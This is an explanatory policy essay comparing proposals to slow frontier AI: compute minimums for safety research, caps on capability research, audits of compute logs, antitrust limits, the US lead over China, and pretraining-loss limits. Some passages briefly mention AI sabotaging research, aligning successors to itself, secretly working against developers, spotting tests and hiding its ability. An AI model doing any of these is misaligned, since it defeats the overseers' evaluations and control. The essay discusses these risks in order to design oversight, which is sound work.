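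The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes two minimums that the US government would enforce. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers. They would also have to use at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, or give that compute to outside nonprofits. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research, including training. The customer minimum alone would slow capability research, but the group recommends both so that companies keep earning revenue while safety research grows.

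The two minimums together leave less than 7 percent of compute for anything else, but 7 percent of the chips in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company sit idle. Such a company could comply only if the rule excluded idle chips, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count them before setting the percentages.

Dean and Larsen would instead set a maximum share of compute for capability research. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent while the customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers safeguard classifiers, idle chips and research that doesn't advance capabilities. If classifiers and idle chips keep their earlier 4 and 7 percent, that research gets about 18 percent. However, a company could comply by giving all the freed compute to customers and none to safety.

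| Allocation | Customers | Capability research | Safety or other research | Safety's share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's example, no pacing | 19% | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| Dean and Larsen's example, with pacing | 51% | 20% | about 18% | about 47% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70% | 5% | 25% | 83% |
| Bengio and colleagues | no rule | no rule | no rule | 33% of the budget |

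If safety work did nothing to advance capabilities, the AI Futures Project's minimums would be enough even if alignment needed five times as much work as capabilities. The group expects some spillover, though, and assumes that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on them directly. The minimums would then be enough if alignment needed up to two and a half times as much work.

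Slower capability research also gives safety more calendar time. Suppose a takeoff lasts 18 months when capability research gets 66 percent of compute. By Gan's equations, it would last about 25 months at 20 percent and about 30 months under the AI Futures Project's minimums, counting the spillover.

A fixed percentage allows more capability research every month as the company's compute grows. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, 20 percent of a company's compute after about ten months would equal 66 percent of what it had at the start. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for its own research. This cap would not loosen as the company grew, but it would also limit safety research unless the rule exempted it.

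### When would a minimum apply?

The AI Futures Project wants strict limits by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile yet, but all support a trial now, with a safety minimum of about 5 to 20 percent, to work out how the rules should operate.

Another forum post, from November 2026, proposes a minimum of 25 percent for safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 158. Under this rule, a company that advanced faster would have to raise its safety share sooner. But the post's analogy with nuclear plants is weak support for the 25 percent figure. Engineers know how reactors fail and can work out what it costs to prevent each failure, whereas nobody knows how much work it will take to align a model that scores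 205.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes a threshold for shifting resources but no minimum percentage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

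They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and for now they recommend only preparations that would waste little if the danger never arrives. In a companion post, Fist and Khan give reasons the danger might not arrive, including compute bottlenecks, diminishing returns and the possibility that progress on easily checked tasks won't carry over to messier ones. On their view, a fixed percentage would be hard to justify today, but a company that had made no preparations could not quickly shift its research toward safety when the threshold was reached.

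In a September 2026 essay summarized by the law firm Holland & Knight, Dario Amodei argues for slowing down mainly because safety research and testing aren't keeping pace with AI development. He says the use of AI to develop AI is shortening the time between model generations. He wants companies to spend enough time and resources aligning and testing their most capable models before releasing them or using them to train successors. His three steps are outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and global coordination. In Holland & Knight's account, none of these steps includes a minimum share of labor or compute for alignment.

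Anthropic adopted a small version of this idea on November 30. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research but can use it immediately for alignment, security and safety work. During those two weeks, all of the newest model's research labor goes to that work. If a new frontier model arrived every two months, this would cover almost a quarter of each model's time as the newest, although older models could do capability research throughout.

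Anthropic also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capability research. If a new model were ready every two months, each model's successor would be ready by the time the model could start that research. The AI Futures Project suggests a delay of about nine months as an alternative to compute minimums, partly because it would postpone an AI's chance to sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

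The AI Futures Project doesn't think a constant share is the best rule, because most of the extra time would come at low capability levels. The group would rather have that time late in the takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AIs can do more useful safety research. This conflicts with Gan's result that early compute is best, partly because in his baseline, better AIs don't make safety research more productive.

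Ideally, the group would limit risk directly, for example to 1 percent existential risk per month as judged by outside assessors. But assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit has the advantage of applying equally to every frontier company.

### From records to a published percentage

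Dean and Larsen describe how a company could measure its allocation and let outsiders check it:

1. **Log every job.** The company records how many GPU-hours each job uses, on which chips, when and for whom. A research job's record also includes its code and data, the agent that started it, and any further jobs it starts. For customer traffic, the company records the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and whether the output later feeds into training. It keeps the text too, unless the customer has an agreement that prevents this.
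2. **Convert and classify.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the work into capability research and everything else, and the company estimates how many chips were idle.
3. **Publish the split.** Every two weeks, for example, the company publishes its allocation, the method and chip conversion rates it used, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
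4. **Sample the projects.** The report also describes about 30 projects that the company did not count as capability research. The company picks them at random, giving projects that use more compute a greater chance of selection.
5. **Let an outside auditor check it.** The auditor verifies the published report.

The log prevents a company from leaving out compute, as long as the auditor can compare the logged total with the company's chips. The links between jobs matter most as agents take over research, because an agent working on a safety project might start a large training run. Without the link, a reviewer looking only at the run's code might not know why the agent started it.

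If a company can mislabel what its hours are for, it has little to gain from miscounting them. Dean and Larsen count work that serves both alignment and capabilities as capability research, which avoids many arguments about a project's main purpose. But if capability research is capped at 20 percent, training a model to follow instructions would compete with experiments on faster algorithms for that share. A company might then do less of the alignment work that also improves its products.

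### How much could an audit miss?

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic procedure wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure to cheat, but no frontier company appears to have tried the scheme.

If the error is 6 percent of all compute, it matters more when the limit on capability research is lower. Suppose research speed grows with the square root of compute. A company that reported using 20 percent for capability research might be using 26, which would speed up that research by about 14 percent. A company that reported 5 percent might be using 11, which would speed it up by almost 50 percent. The audit would therefore work reasonably well for Dean and Larsen's example and poorly for the AI Futures Project's minimums.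 If the error is instead 6 percent of the reported figure, it would hardly matter in either case.

Sampling should catch large-scale mislabeling. If a tenth of the compute that a company classed as non-capability research were really capability research, a random sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabeled project 96 percent of the time. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent per report. But readers have to recognize the problem from a short description. If they did so only half the time, the chances of catching a mislabeled project would fall to 79 and 26 percent.

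Repeated reports would improve the odds, unless the company misdescribed the same kind of project in the same way each time. An honest company could do this too, since its researchers may believe a project is about safety when it mostly makes the model more capable.

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the safety research that counts toward the minimum. A company that used that compute for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

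The group would start the minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of that compute for capabilities. By default, companies would publish the results of every job on the safety compute and nearly all the code, with exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditor for further exceptions, but the auditor would make sure any capability advance became public. The government would raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent once the rules were producing safety research without too much capability progress.

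Publication could also make the research less useful. A company would hesitate to test a safety method with its best production code if it had to release that code. It might test the method on an older system instead, and the result might not apply to the newest one. If that became common, the AI Futures Project would consider having auditors classify the research themselves and estimate how much the company would gain from using the research's capability findings.

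A company can also get capability work from outside its own research budget, and neither publication nor sampling of internal projects would reveal this. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' traffic. Dean and Larsen would require companies to state in each report that they aren't using outside compute to get around the limit.

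### Who would check?

Companies have recently given outsiders more access to their research. OpenAI signed agreements on November 16, 2026, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that evaluate AI systems. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

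Apollo's four research questions don't cover how OpenAI divides its compute, and Apollo's contract restricts what it can publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

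Those terms would suit a compute audit fairly well. The percentages reveal few technical secrets, so a company would have less reason to redact them than Anthropic had with METR's evidence on what was speeding up its research. The descriptions of sampled projects are more sensitive, but a company that redacted many of them would weaken its claim, and the auditor could publish how many the company withheld.

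Companies also need to face consequences for false reports. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with legal liability. Anthropic's recent delay in training its next model shows why the channel matters. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't verify the originally planned start date, but still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

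Voluntary promises are much harder to verify and enforce. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the September 2026 White House accord by the standard for US agreements on foreign investment, which must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the six companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge used firmer language but had no agreed way to measure the share.

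### Would Chinese developers catch up?

The most common objection to a limit on American companies is that Chinese developers would keep going. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

A limit would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods American companies have already proven, and buy the same training material months later for less. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about seven months behind on released models, and perhaps nine counting models that American companies use internally before release.

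The same article reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which by itself should put them 13 months ahead. Distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about half of that lead. ChinaTalk predicts that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

The estimate allows a rough comparison of the proposals. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Cutting capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute would remove about 1.7 doublings and eventually reduce the 13-month lead to between 7 and 8 months. The AI Futures Project's minimums, counting spillover, would reduce it to about 4. Both results depend on Chinese developers keeping their own allocation unchanged and on each doubling staying equally valuable. Distillation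 would shrink the remaining lead further, though by less than it does today if American models improved more slowly.

Dean and Larsen's example therefore looks compatible with the United States keeping its lead. The AI Futures Project's minimums could use up most of the lead if they stayed in place long enough. The group would accept that for a limited time. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, and the United States could speed up again if China came close.

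It also argues that a fast American program might not preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If China could steal each new model, racing ahead would help both countries. A slower program would give companies time to improve their security. This is a good reason to spend some of the extra time and compute on security, which neither proposal would guarantee.

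The publication rule would also let Chinese developers read the research. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research only under an international agreement such as Plan A, and publishing just the safety research under a US-only rule.

### Would an agreement be legal?

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that no company wants to slow down first. A minimum share would therefore be easier to adopt if the companies agreed on it. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to develop products more slowly could be illegal even if everyone involved wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

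Holland & Knight explain that courts apply one of two tests under the Sherman Act. Some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, are illegal regardless of their actual effects. For agreements that are part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A pacing agreement could fall under the first test, and a safety justification would then probably not make it legal.

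In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from a professional society that had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Unlike that ban, a minimum safety share would leave companies free to compete on price and quality, but it would reduce what they could spend on making better products.

According to Holland & Knight, companies that invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own development schedule are in a much better position than companies that agree to slow down together. A minimum of 5 or 10 percent for safety would look more like joint investment. The AI Futures Project's two minimums would amount to an agreement to limit capability research to 5 percent, so companies could hardly present them as only a safety investment.

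The simplest solution is for the government to impose the rule, as the AI Futures Project assumes it would. Companies would then be obeying a law instead of agreeing with each other, although the government would need the authority to impose it. Amodei suggests government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions for some forms of coordination. Existing exemptions, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection, and the White House accord has no legal force, so it doesn't waive antitrust restrictions.

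Antitrust law is a much weaker objection to measurement. Amodei's first step, placing outside evaluators within each company, doesn't require competitors to coordinate. One company could publish its own audited allocation without the others. If several did, each could see whether its rivals were cutting safety's share and decide independently how to respond.

### Limits on loss instead of shares

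Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggests shared limits on what companies build, whatever share of their compute they use to build it. His proposal, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), bases the limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The published loss is an average over text the model hasn't seen.

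On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, equivalent to giving the correct token a 40 percent probability. A later model, at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit and not pass it until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

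A loss limit would capture gains in compute efficiency, which a compute share misses. If researchers found a way to train equally good models with half the compute, a company could advance faster without changing its share, but the improvement would show in its models' loss. An employee of METR, speaking personally, made this point in comments collected by Mowshowitz, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. With a loss limit, an auditor also wouldn't have to decide which research was about safety.

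But pretraining loss misses everything that happens later in training, as Pachocki acknowledges. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The table uses his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

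| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results, to train o1 and o3 to reason. This made them much more capable but barely changed the loss.

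Kaplan also objects that a company could alter its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. His third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Models with larger pretraining runs also showed less misalignment on Anthropic's automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The test results are weaker evidence because models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested.

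Compute limits do not have this gap. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a GPU-hour of reinforcement learning for a more capable model counts the same as a GPU-hour of pretraining, so a company would gain nothing by switching from one to the other. A cap on the size of individual training runs would be less effective. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap above that level would not have restricted them.

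Loss limits also don't guarantee any compute for safety. A company that reached the limit could move its pretraining chips to reinforcement learning or to serving customers and leave safety's share at 6 percent. It would have a reason to give safety more, since it couldn't pass the limit until researchers reached the monitoring milestone. But if every company had to wait for the same milestone, each might leave the expensive research to the others. A minimum safety share would prevent that, as long as companies used it for work on the milestone.

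Kaplan would track several measures alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project would use capability measurements to adjust the compute minimums, so that companies had to give up more research compute if progress went faster than the government intended. Because companies could make their models look weaker than they are, the group would include private benchmarks and let auditors train unreleased models on research tasks to check for hidden ability. The auditors would therefore need access to the models as well as the compute records.
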